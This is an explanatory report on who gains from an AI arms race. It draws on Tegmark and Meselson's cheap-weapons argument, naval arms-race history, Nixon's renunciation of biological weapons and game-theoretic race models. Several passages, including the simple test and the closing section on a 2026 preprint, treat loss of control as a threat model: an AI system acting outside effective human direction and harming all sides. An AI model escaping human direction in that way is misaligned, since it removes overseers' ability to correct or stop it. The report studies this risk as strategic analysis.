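# Does a dominant power gain from an AI arms race, and why do rogue states and terrorists face different incentives?

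## The question, the actors and the argument in outline

An AI arms race is a competition between states to build the most capable general AI systems, weapons that use artificial intelligence, or both. Analysts began to describe such a race in the mid-2010s, and most of what they have written since concerns the United States and China. Much of that writing is about how dangerous the race is for everyone, but a narrower question is who gains from it.

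One view is that the strongest power gains least from an AI arms race. It risks losing its lead to weaker states, and a cheap weapon is worth most to those who could never afford the old ones. If that is right, a dominant power that starts a race ends up arming its weakest enemies. The opposing view is that AI favors those with money, chips and engineers, which the strongest power has in abundance, and that it must race anyway because its rivals will race whether or not it does. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects AI to change what military power depends on, and finds its likely effects on counterterrorism and nonproliferation (efforts to keep a weapon or capability from spreading to more actors) increasingly worrying.

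### The actors

The dominant power, or leader, is the state with the largest military and technological advantage at a given time. In most writing on AI, this is the United States. A challenger is a state close enough behind the leader to overtake it, and the usual example is China.

A rogue state is a weaker, isolated government that defies the rules the leading powers uphold. The label is contested, partly because the leading powers are the ones who apply it, and this report uses it without endorsing it. A terrorist group is a non-state group that attacks civilians for political or religious ends and holds little or no territory. Territory matters for deterrence, which means preventing an act by making its expected punishment exceed its gain. A group with no cities, bases or industry has little that an enemy can threaten. These boundaries are rough. Islamic State governed cities in Iraq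 and Syria for several years, and during that time it had many targets its enemies could bomb.

### Two races under one name

The phrase "AI arms race" runs together two competitions that differ in almost everything that bears on who gains.

The weapons race is a race to field AI-enabled weapons, above all autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. These weapons do not require advanced AI. *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) reports that the AI professor Toby Walsh expected militaries to begin with "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians. The frontier race is a race to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and perhaps eventually superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains.

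The Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines for beneficial AI, have separate principles against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and, as Conn points out, on the risks of companies racing to create AI. The term "arms race" has since been used more loosely. The physicist Max Tegmark, who had helped to start the campaign against autonomous weapons, told Euronews (2024) of an "arms race within the United States between different companies", which involves neither weapons nor rival states. Others doubt that the term fits even where states and weapons are involved. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in a conversation summarised by Rodriguez, put AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget and preferred to speak of an "adoption competition" over who puts the technology to use.

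The distinction matters because an argument that holds for one race may fail for the other. A poor state or a militia might buy a small armed drone, but not a frontier training run. The training run could also bring a much larger prize, a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) draws a similar distinction when it considers whether artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. A change in the nuclear balance would matter most between great powers, while the spread of destructive power would help weak actors.

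According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, even human-level AI assistance could help non-state groups acquire biological, chemical or cyber weapons, while a superintelligence would give whoever commanded it dominance over everyone who lacked one. Both could happen, one after the other or together. The frontier race can contribute to the weapons race as its products get cheaper and leak to other groups, but the two races need not have the same winners.

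### The argument as premises

Set out in steps, the argument that a dominant power loses from an AI arms race runs as follows.

1. The leader already has a military advantage, which rests on expensive forces that others cannot match.
2. Winning the race would add less to the leader's position than the spread of the new weapons would take away.
3. The new weapons are cheap, or soon become cheap.
4. Once a major power develops and mass-produces them, they spread to challengers, and then to rogue states and terrorist groups.
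5. Threats of punishment do not reliably stop rogue states and terrorist groups from using what they acquire.

If all five hold, the race leaves the leader worse off, so the leader should want it never to start. Rogue states and terrorist groups gain most, since they have little or no lead to lose and can now obtain a weapon that used to be beyond them.

The fifth premise matters more to the size of the danger than to the logic of the argument. If threats deterred everybody, cheap weapons could spread widely but mostly stay in storage, and the leader would lose much less. The fourth premise is about what causes the spread as well as the spread itself, and much of the argument depends on that causal claim.

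The third premise is most plausible for the weapons race. So is the second, because a good drone design is unlikely to give anyone lasting command over everyone else. In the frontier race, the third premise is false at first, though it may become true later. The second is in real doubt there, because the United States' current lead might be small compared with a decisive strategic advantage.

### Where the argument comes from

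Its first prominent use for AI was in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), a petition that researchers presented on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. The institute is a non-profit, co-founded by Tegmark, that works on large-scale risks from technology. Tegmark wrote the letter with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In an early count, the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers.

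The signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Their definition included armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet set criteria, but excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, for which humans choose the targets. Their main reason was that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, do not need costly materials that are hard to get, so every significant military power would be able to mass-produce them. The weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and would in time reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market.

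That gives the third and fourth premises but not the conclusion about winners and losers, since the signatories held only that a military AI arms race would not benefit humanity. One can believe that a race is bad for humanity and that the strongest power still comes out ahead.

Two years later, Tegmark (2017) took the argument further in *Life 3.0*, a popular book on the future of AI. He describes a dinner in 2016 with Henry Kissinger, who as national security adviser had persuaded President Nixon that a ban on biological weapons would serve American security. On Tegmark's account, the reasoning was that the United States was already a superpower because of its conventional and nuclear forces, and so had more to lose than to gain from a biological arms race of uncertain outcome. (The biologist Matthew Meselson, who wrote papers for Kissinger on the subject, argues similarly in the Future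 of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019) that a rich power should want weapons of mass destruction to be expensive.) Russell joined the conversation, which turned to autonomous weapons. Tegmark thinks exactly the same argument applies to them. In his view the biggest winners of such a race would be minor rogue states and terrorist groups, not superpowers, because they could buy the weapons on the black market after somebody else had paid to develop them.

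He also says that small killer drones are likely to cost little more than a smartphone once factories mass-produce them. The user would upload a photograph and an address, and the drone would fly there, identify and kill the person, and then destroy itself so that nobody learns who sent it. This anonymity bears on the fifth premise, because a state cannot punish an attacker it cannot identify. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh raised the same worry in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons* about cheap micro-robots that could kill thousands anonymously.

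Tegmark's argument combines an analogy with a forecast, but he doesn't estimate what the drone would cost. He relies on Russell's expectation that smarter weapons will need less material, firepower and money for each death. That is reasonable, but it gives little indication of how soon this will happen or what defences will cost by then. Tegmark also groups the superpowers together against weaker actors, which is slightly different from separating the leader from everyone else. In VentureBeat's *Physicist Max Tegmark on the promise and pitfalls of artificial intelligence*, an interview given after the book, he said that the superpowers know they are "top dog", and that America doesn't want Islamic State to have cheap autonomous weapons, just as Vladimir Putin doesn't want Chechen separatists to have them. But a leader also has to watch its challenger. The challenger shares the leader's interest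 in keeping drones from terrorists, but has every reason to want the leader's advantage to shrink.

### A simple test

The argument is easier to check when its parts stand in one line. The test that follows is this text's own device and comes from no source. An actor builds a weapon, or buys one, if

G > K + qL + E

G is what the actor gains from having the weapon. K is the burden of paying for it, not a sum in dollars, so the same weapon has a higher K for an actor with a small budget than for one with a large budget. The chance of punishment, q, is multiplied by the loss if punished, L, so a one-in-two chance of losing 6 counts as a loss of 3. E is the existing advantage that the actor loses when others copy the weapon.

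The numbers below are invented and only show how the test works. G is 10 for everyone, so all the differences come from the right-hand side.

| Actor | G | K | qL | E | K + qL + E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 14 | Abstains |
| Rogue state | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | Builds |
| Terrorist group | 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Cannot build until K falls below 10 |

The leader can easily afford the weapon and has little punishment to fear, so it abstains only because of E. The rogue state pays more and runs a greater risk of punishment, but it has no lead to protect. Punishment would have to weigh twice as much, 6 instead of 3, for the rogue state just to break even. Only the price stops the terrorist group, so it would build the weapon if it became cheap enough. A challenger with the leader's price and risk would build as long as its own E stayed below 8, which is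 likely if the weapon's spread mainly erodes the leader's margin over the challenger.

If mass production cuts K to 1 for everybody, the leader's balance stays at minus 4, the rogue state's rises from 3 to 6, and the terrorist group's rises from minus 20 to 9. The terrorists move from last place to first, and the new ranking is the one we would expect from Tegmark's claim.

A different G can reverse these conclusions. If the prize is a decisive strategic advantage and the leader's G is 100, an E of 12 hardly matters and the leader races, while the terrorist group stays out because it cannot afford a frontier system. The test also has no term for loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside effective human direction and may harm all sides, regardless of who built it.

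### Whose choice causes the copying

The weak point is E, which counts against building only if the leader's choice causes the copying. If the others will build the weapon whatever the leader does, the leader loses the 12 either way. It ends at minus 12 if it abstains and at minus 4 if it builds, because it then at least has the weapon. E no longer affects the decision, so the test becomes 10 > 2 and the leader builds, although it would still have preferred that nobody did.

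In an intermediate case, the others have a 50% chance of building if the leader abstains and are certain to build if it builds. Only half of E, or 6, then counts toward the total, which comes to 8, so the leader still builds. With these numbers, its decision to build must raise the chance of copying by more than about 67 percentage points before restraint is the better choice, which is a demanding condition.

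Tegmark's argument that the condition can hold depends on scale. He told VentureBeat that a lone builder selling a homemade device is very different from a superpower producing such weapons by the million. The weapons would remain a nuisance unless they were mass-produced, in which case they would flood black markets everywhere. On this view, the leader's factories lower K for the terrorist group, so the leader pays for the fall in price and is then harmed by it.

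Evan Ackerman, a journalist, rejected the premise in the week the letter came out. In a passage reproduced in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots*, he argued that nobody could prevent autonomous armed robots from existing, and that the sensible course was to make them ethical. *AI and Cheap Weapons* describes how frontier AI capabilities could spread without the leader deciding to release anything. More efficient algorithms keep lowering the cost of training a model with weapons capabilities, much as strong cryptography escaped government control once computing became cheap. How fast capabilities spread from the leader to others is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between drones and AI models.

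The 2015 letter itself states that a global race is virtually inevitable if "any major military power" pushes ahead, so the leader's restraint is worth little unless the challenger holds back too. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Conn that it takes two to race and that each side will say the other is racing. The argument therefore supports a ban that binds every major power much better than it supports the leader stopping alone.

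## How a new or cheap weapon can cost the strongest power its lead

The strongest power can lose its lead to a new weapon in two ways. The weapon can make the leader's existing forces obsolete, so that rivals who were far behind are now almost level with it. It can also be cheap enough to give weaker actors what only the leader could afford before. Either way, the leader loses an advantage it already had, which is the term E in the test above.

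A rich leading power can usually deal with obsolescence by spending. If every country has to start again with a new kind of battleship, the one with the most shipyards will probably end up ahead again, though it will have paid twice for the same position. Spending works less well against a cheap weapon, because the leader's own stock doesn't stop others from buying theirs. Britain's navy faced both problems between 1856 and 1922. The United States faced the problem of a cheap weapon in the 1960s, with biological weapons, and Tegmark uses its decision to give them up as a precedent for AI.

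### Costly new ships

In June 1858 Sir Baldwin Walker, who oversaw the design of British warships as Surveyor of the Navy, told the Admiralty that because Britain already had such a large navy, it was not in its interest to start a costly new class of ship until a foreign power forced it to. It would then be absolutely necessary to match the new ships. France had by then begun work on *Gloire*, a wooden battleship with iron armour. Britain ordered the iron-hulled *Warrior* in 1859, launched it at the end of 1860, and had overtaken France in ironclads by the end of the decade.

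Walker's policy was to let the challenger pay for the experiment and then outbuild it. A leader can wait like this if it can detect the new weapon early and, once it starts building, build faster than its rival. Both conditions held for armoured ships. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) counts the Anglo-French naval competition among the typical arms races of the past, which involved large, complex weapons that were hard to disguise and easy to tell apart from anything civilian.

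Half a century later Britain did the opposite. In February 1906 the navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which carried ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and its turbines made it faster than any of them. It made every older battleship seem inferior, and Britain had more of those than any other country. Sir Frederick Richards, a former head of the navy, complained that Britain had in effect scrapped its whole fleet when the fleet was at its strongest. Germany began building its own dreadnoughts in 1907, and its large deficit in older ships now mattered much less.

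Whether this was a blunder depends on what other countries would have done. The US Congress had authorised two battleships armed only with big guns in 1905, and Japan had laid down a similar ship before Britain began *Dreadnought*. If the old fleet was about to lose its value anyway, Britain lost little by moving first and gained a head start. It still had more dreadnoughts than Germany when war came in 1914, but its lead was smaller than before and expensive to keep. By 1912 the Admiralty had stopped trying to match the next two navies combined and aimed for a 60% lead over Germany.

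### Cheap ways to attack trade

Armoured ships threatened Britain's lead in battleships, and privateers, which cost much less, threatened its trade. Privateers were privately owned ships that governments licensed to capture enemy merchant vessels, and a country with hardly any navy could send out dozens of them. In the Declaration of Paris of 1856, Britain, France and five other powers abolished privateering. In return, Britain accepted a rule it had long resisted, that a neutral ship could carry an enemy's goods, other than contraband, without fear of capture.

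The United States refused to join the ban on privateering. William Marcy, the Secretary of State, objected that it favoured countries with large navies, and he offered to sign only if navies also stopped capturing private property at sea, which Britain would not accept. When the Confederacy began to license privateers against Northern shipping in 1861, the Union government tried to join the ban. It was now the stronger naval power in its own war, and it viewed the ban much as Britain did.

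Britain tried again with submarines after German ones came close to cutting off its supplies in 1917. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, it proposed abolishing submarines and offered to scrap its own. France led the refusal, arguing that a country unable to afford many battleships needed submarines to defend itself. The United States, Italy and Japan did not want abolition either. The conference limited battleships and aircraft carriers but not the number of submarines. The delegates agreed on rules to protect merchant ships from submarine attack, but France never ratified them and they never took effect. German submarines were sinking British merchant ships again less than twenty years later.

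Privateering did not return on any scale, so the ban of 1856 succeeded where the later one failed. One difference is that Britain won support for the first ban by making a concession that other trading nations wanted. In 1921 it proposed that every country give up weapons that Britain needed less than anyone else, and the weaker navies could see that Britain would benefit.

States other than the dominant power may also want to freeze military technology, as Russia did in the 1890s. In 1898 Tsar Nicholas II called for an international conference on limiting armaments. His ministers had learned that Austria-Hungary was about to buy quick-firing field guns, and Russia could not easily pay for guns of its own on top of the rifles it was already buying. When the conference met at The Hague in 1899, Russia's delegates proposed that states stop enlarging their armies and military budgets for five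 years. Germany led the opposition, and the conference adopted only a statement that limits on military spending would be desirable and a few narrower bans, such as one on shells that spread poison gas.

Russia wanted a freeze because it was falling behind and could not afford the next round, while Britain in 1858 wanted to avoid the next round because it was ahead in the current one. A state's support for a freeze is therefore weak evidence of whether it is leading. A leading state that proposes a freeze may find allies among countries that are short of money, but the states best placed for the next round may refuse, as they did with Russia.

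A few episodes don't show how often leaders think like Walker, but they do make the argument's second premise credible, since a dominant power has more than once treated its lead as a reason not to start. They give less support to the idea that holding back keeps the lead safe, because France was building *Gloire* regardless of what the Admiralty preferred.

### Meselson at Fort Detrick

Biological weapons use living organisms, or the poisons they produce, to cause harm. In the early 1960s the US Army was developing them at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped show how DNA copies itself, came across the programme almost by accident. In the summer of 1963 the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired him and five other academics. It assigned him to nuclear weapons in Europe, which he knew nothing about, and he asked to work on chemical and biological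 weapons instead.

Meselson went first to the CIA, which had suspicions about other countries' biological weapons but little hard knowledge, and then to Fort Detrick. In his 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he described a seven-storey building there with fake windows. His guide, the immunologist Leroy Fothergill, said it held a large fermenter for making anthrax. When Meselson asked why the United States wanted anthrax, Fothergill answered that biological weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones.

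Meselson decided that the problem with biological weapons was that they were cheap. The high price of nuclear weapons protects the countries that can afford them, because most of their enemies can't. If such a country develops a weapon that kills as many people for far less money, it gives up that protection. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at the age of 94, he said it would be best for the United States if only it could afford weapons that destructive, and next best if only its friends could. He compared a cheap strategic weapon to a hydrogen bomb that cost a dollar.

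The argument relies only on self-interest, and Meselson valued it for that reason. Any reasonable official could accept it, so he thought stopping the programme would not be hard. He also opposed the programme because he disliked seeing biology used this way and feared a kind of war that nobody could see beginning or ending, in which one country quietly damaged another's crops or health for years.

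### From Harvard to the White House

Meselson first took the argument to McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, who had hired him at Harvard. Bundy promised to keep biological weapons out of the war plans, but their development continued. When the director of the arms control agency asked for a White House review, Bundy said he was too busy and the agency should do it. The subject reached cabinet level only after West Germany asked for authority to use the American chemical weapons stored on its territory. Meselson recalled in the Statecraft interview that many more people then read what he was writing.

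Meselson also tried to get the subject into newspapers around the country. He met or telephoned about 30 science journalists whose names he got from an editor at the *Washington Post*. In 1968, Richard Nixon won the presidency and chose Henry Kissinger as his national security adviser. Kissinger and Meselson had worked in neighbouring buildings at Harvard, eaten lunch in the same kitchen, and attended the same arms control seminar. When they met by chance at Boston airport, Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

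He wrote them for a president who had to choose among options, so he tried to argue for and against each one in a few pages. The first was about the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits using chemical and biological weapons in war and had never been joined by the United States. In it he argued that America should stay out of germ warfare altogether.

According to the official summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, however, it was Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, who asked for an immediate review of the programmes in 1969. Kissinger passed the idea to Nixon, who ordered a study of American policy on chemical and biological warfare. Laird later reminded a subordinate in a handwritten note that he had requested the study himself. He also wanted officials to stop using the single term "CBW", because it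 lumped the chemical weapons programme together with biological research. Separating the two made it easier to give up one and keep the other.

The Pentagon was late with its contribution. Kissinger chaired a meeting in the White House Situation Room on 30 October 1969. The National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) lists participants from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The participants sent the working paper back for changes, including a clearer line between offensive and defensive research. The full National Security Council considered the revised 51-page report on 18 November.

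A week later Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He also decided to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate and to support a British draft treaty that would ban the weapons themselves. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger ordered a yearly review of the remaining research.

The council's review had concluded that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. In public, Nixon stressed their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Neither reason is Meselson's, and the State Department's summaries of the documents don't mention the danger of a cheap weapon in other hands, although summaries of a sentence or two could easily leave it out.

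### How much the price argument mattered

Some of the best evidence that the argument influenced the decision is Kissinger's dinner conversation with Tegmark in 2016, although that took place 47 years later and Kissinger was talking to someone who admired the decision. A writer who was not involved reached a similar view. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* calls it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", which hostile Third World countries could use to counter the US nuclear arsenal. Secret field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, but on this account Nixon deliberately tried to mislead other governments into thinking the weapons were not worth the trouble.

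There is more direct evidence that the weapons had little military use, some of it from Meselson. He told the Future of Life Institute that none of the armed services wanted them. The Air Force could not calculate how many aircraft it would need to kill a given number of people, Army commanders worried about infecting their own soldiers, and the Navy wanted its ships clean. Officers who made a career in chemical and biological weapons seldom rose above colonel, which he took as a sign that the services cared little about the field. Cross and Carus think the same holds for states in general. By their count, only about two dozen countries have run organised programmes since 1900, most of them small and short-lived, and Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War are the only known large-scale use. They add that governments will readily agree to give up a weapon that seems useless, especially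 if doing so earns them diplomatic credit.

The field trials are consistent with this, because a weapon can kill many people and still be of little use to a commander, who needs to know roughly whom it will kill and when. Redlich, in *Down with the Sickness*, points out that most agents take days to have any effect, and a battle may be over by then.

Having nuclear weapons also made it easier for Nixon to give up biological ones. William Safire, one of his speechwriters, recalled asking him whether the United States should keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent. Nixon replied that he would never use them and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, disagrees that nuclear weapons were an adequate substitute. He argues that chemical and biological weapons gave leaders a step between conventional and nuclear war,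 and helped American forces that expected to face larger armies.

Washington also faced public pressure. The war in Vietnam was at its height, and the American use of herbicides and tear gas there drew criticism at home and abroad. The Soviet Union had submitted its own proposals for a ban to the UN General Assembly. Charles Yost, the US ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if Washington had no settled position.

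The best test is to compare biological weapons with chemical ones, which Nixon considered in the same review. Chemical weapons were fairly cheap too, and Meselson himself says that they could reach terrorists. A government that mainly feared cheap weapons would have had good reason to give up both, but Nixon kept the chemical arsenal and renounced only its first use. Meselson agreed that the United States needed chemical weapons for as long as the Soviet Union had them. Masks and protective suits slow soldiers down, so an army has a real advantage if it can force its enemy to wear them without having to wear them itself. Military usefulness can explain why Nixon treated the two kinds of weapon differently, while the American nuclear arsenal cannot, because the United States had it in either case.

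The decision on toxins a few months later is the clearest case of Meselson's personal influence, and price played no part in it. Toxins are poisons made by living things, though chemists can synthesise some of them. Nixon's announcement had not covered them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them and the State Department wanted to renounce them. In his paper for the president, Kissinger recommended a compromise that banned toxins from living organisms but allowed the same toxins if they were made in a laboratory. Meselson wrote a paper in favour of giving up all toxins. It included a section on the president's authority and credibility, built around a *Washington Post* editorial's question of how Nixon could renounce one horror and accept botulism. In February 1970 Nixon chose to renounce toxins however they were made. Meselson recounts in the Statecraft interview that Kissinger later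 told him the section on authority and credibility was the only thing that had mattered to the president.

Meselson's recollections differ slightly between two interviews. He remembers the editorial contrasting botulism with typhoid in one and with nerve gas in the other. The main story is the same in both, and in it he had real influence on the outcome. But when his argument reached the administration, the Defense Secretary had already asked for the review, and the armed services had little interest in the weapon.

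The less useful a weapon is to the leading power, the smaller the risk of cheap copies needed to justify restraint. With the invented numbers of the earlier test, restraint was better only if building the weapon raised the chance of copying by more than about 67 percentage points. If the weapon is worth only 3 to the leader instead of 10, its gain after cost and risk falls from 8 to 1, and a rise of a little over 8 percentage points is enough. The United States was in roughly this position in 1969. It had so little to gain that a modest risk was reason enough to stop, so Meselson did not have to prove that an American programme would put anthrax in everyone's hands.

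### The Soviet programme

The British draft became the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and possession of biological weapons but has no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed the convention but kept making the weapons. Cross and Carus describe a programme that lasted more than six decades, employed tens of thousands of people and probably produced effective munitions. US intelligence grossly underestimated the programme. A former head of the National Intelligence Council called this the worst American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

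In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which Meselson at first found plausible. He later took a team to the city, and in 1994 they published evidence that the spores had drifted downwind from the site. By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the convention.

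The United States gave up its biological weapons while the Soviet Union kept its own. The American loss seems to have been small, although Mauroni's argument implies that an American arsenal would have deterred the Soviet one. The United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation, and the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons against it. It isn't even clear that Soviet commanders had plans to use them on a battlefield, since Cross and Carus note that little evidence of any doctrine has come to light. The American money and scientists went to other work, and parts of Fort Detrick became a cancer research centre.

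The Soviet case is stronger evidence against the idea that the leader's restraint prevents copying. The Soviet programme began before the American renunciation and continued after it. Ken Alibek, who had been one of the programme's senior officials before he emigrated in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying and had kept a secret programme. A challenger that doesn't believe the leader has stopped will behave as if the leader had not. Nixon may also have wanted to signal that these weapons were worthless, but if so, he clearly did not convince Moscow.

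It is harder to judge whether American restraint slowed the spread of biological weapons to weaker states. Cross and Carus put the peak at ten active programmes in the late 1970s, after the United States had given up its own and the Biological Weapons Convention had come into force. The number has fallen since. In April 2025 the US government said that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, that Iran still intended to research biological weapons, and that some Chinese activities raised concerns. Cross and Carus attribute the decline mainly to the weapons' lack of military value. They think the international taboo mattered less, because challenges to it have grown in recent years without a matching rise in programmes. If they are right, American restraint explains only a small part of the decline.

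The claim that biological weapons are cheap is also open to question, and Meselson heard it from a man whose programme depended on it. Growing anthrax is cheap, but an arsenal that can reliably kill people over a wide area costs more, and only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have developed one. Redlich lists the added expenses, including secure laboratories, research to keep a strain deadly, and a sprayer that spreads the agent without destroying it. He considers the research a fairly low hurdle for a state but a real barrier for a terrorist group. Biological weapons may therefore have been cheap compared with hydrogen bombs but still too expensive for most of the people Meselson was worried about.

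The renunciation was therefore a good decision, but it is a weak precedent, because the United States gave up a weapon it didn't need and lost little by doing so. Tegmark believes that without such choices there could have been a race between superpowers, followed by cheap germs on the black market and regular bioterrorism. One superpower did build a vast arsenal, but neither the black market nor regular bioterrorism followed. Perhaps they would have if two superpowers had competed openly and sold to their allies, but we can't tell from the record.

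### From germs to autonomous weapons

In 2019, Tegmark told Meselson that people often say to him that autonomous weapons will be great because they will be so cheap. Tegmark thought this was exactly what Fothergill had said about anthrax, and exactly the reason to oppose them. Meselson saw some resemblance, since even one autonomous weapon in the hands of a terrorist could do something very undesirable. But he doubted that anyone could stop these weapons, and said he had not thought enough about war between robots to have a real opinion.

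One of his doubts was where to draw the line. A germ attacks the body in a way no earlier weapon does, so a ban on it can be simple. An autonomous weapon that fires bullets belongs to a series that runs from fists through stones, arrows and guns to piloted drones, with no clear break between what to allow and what to ban. States still discussing limits on autonomous weapons have to decide how much human control is enough, which is harder to define than a biological agent such as anthrax.

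He also pointed out that the US military and its research agency DARPA were very interested in autonomous weapons, whereas no service had wanted biological weapons. This is the more serious difference if military usefulness explains what happened in 1969. In the numbers above, the weapon would be worth 10 to the leader again instead of 3, so the leader would again need strong evidence that its own programme causes the spread before restraint made sense. Autonomous weapons look more like the chemical arsenal that Nixon kept, or the submarines that France would not give up.

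Tegmark answered some of these points by citing the Biological Weapons Convention, which shows that states can agree on a ban without a good way to verify compliance. He thinks stigma can discourage people from making banned weapons. If he tried to make biological weapons at MIT, he said, he would struggle to find a single graduate student in biology who would help. Meselson agreed about stigma. He added that inspectors need not find every hidden weapon, as long as they have a fair chance of finding one and the penalty is heavy.

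The Soviet programme gives little support to either idea. It employed tens of thousands of people, though in a closed system where refusing was difficult. Sverdlovsk gave other governments something very close to the single violation that Meselson describes, and the Soviet Union denied it for more than a decade without severe consequences. Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to check, because an armed drone that waits for a human decision and one that doesn't may differ only in their software.

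The comparison also applies only to cheap AI. *Gloire* and *Dreadnought* are closer precedents for the race to build the most capable systems, because in both cases rich states were competing and a costly invention threatened to devalue the leader's existing fleet. Walker's answer was to wait, watch and then outbuild the challenger. That suited a navy that could see a rival's ship on the slipway and build a better one before the rival's ship changed the balance of power. A leader in AI could rely on this approach only if it learned of a rival's breakthrough in time and could still catch up.

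## When a leader should hold back and a challenger should race: the formal models

Economists and game theorists have tried to work out when a leader should wait, as Walker advised, and when it should race. Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A game-theoretic model reduces a race to a few numbers, such as the size of the lead and the damage an accident would do. No such model can predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but anyone can change an assumption and see whether the advice changes, which it often does for AI races.

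### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observed that poorer or smaller contenders in a power struggle often improve their position relative to richer ones, although one might expect the strong to grow stronger. He argued that the weaker contenders have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into the conflict.

In the model, each side divides its resources between producing goods and buying arms. The two sides then divide everything that both have produced, and their arms settle who gets how much:

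side 1's share = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

F1 and F2 are the two sides' arms, and m measures how decisive an advantage in arms is. If one side has twice its rival's arms, it gets twice as much as the rival when m is 1 and eight times as much when m is 3.

Suppose the stronger side starts with 200 and the weaker with 100. If neither arms and each keeps what it makes, they end with 200 and 100. If m is 1 and each side arms in its own interest, both spend 75 on arms. That leaves 150 to divide, and because their arms are equal, each gets 75. Neither side can do better by changing its arms alone. One more unit of arms would raise a side's share of the 150 by 1/300, a gain of 0.5, but it would also shrink the total by one unit, and that side would lose its half of the unit, also 0.5.

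The stronger side has lost 125 and the weaker side 25. They arm equally because they are fighting over the same pot, so an extra weapon is worth the same to each. The weaker side keeps up by spending three quarters of its resources, while the stronger spends three eighths.

This has a limit. For other values of m, each side would like to spend 150m/(1 + m) on arms. When m is 2, that is 100, which is everything the weaker side has. If m is higher, meaning arms are more decisive, the weaker side has nothing more to spend and the stronger side pulls ahead.

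| m | Stronger side's arms | Weaker side's arms | Left to divide | Stronger side ends with | Weaker side ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither arms | 0 | 0 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 111 | 100 | 89 | 51 | 37 |
| 5 | 119 | 100 | 81 | 57 | 24 |

The stronger side regains its original two-to-one income advantage only when m reaches about 4.3. Even then it ends with less than 100, down from 200 in peace. With these resources, the stronger side loses from conflict at every value of m. The weaker side usually loses too, since it ends with more than its original 100 only if m is below 0.5, but it improves its position relative to its rival.

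This supports the argument that a dominant power has the most to lose, but the model exaggerates the loss. In the model, everything both sides produce is at stake, whereas the United States does not risk its whole economy in a drone race with China. Nobody has measured m for either AI race, but it probably differs between them. Twice as many cheap drones may have roughly twice the effect, which would mean a low m. A decisive strategic advantage would by definition mean a very high m, at which the paradox disappears.

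### Adding a disaster that hits both sides

Hirshleifer's formula, like the earlier test, has no term for loss of control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes loss of control central to its model of two states racing to build superintelligence. The paper is a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It argues that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. Recalculation confirms the paper's algebra, so any doubts should be about its assumptions.

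Each state either races or pauses. Five quantities decide which is better:

- Δ is the capability gap, which is 0 at parity and grows with the leader's advantage.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 the loser does just as well.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, in multiples of the value of winning safely. If C is 3, losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
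- σ is uncertainty. The higher it is, the less the capability gap determines who wins.
- s is the safety level. A pausing state has an s of 1. A racing state has 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15% chance that control fails.

The 15% is an assumption. The paper cites surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% put the chance of a disaster on this scale at 10% or more.

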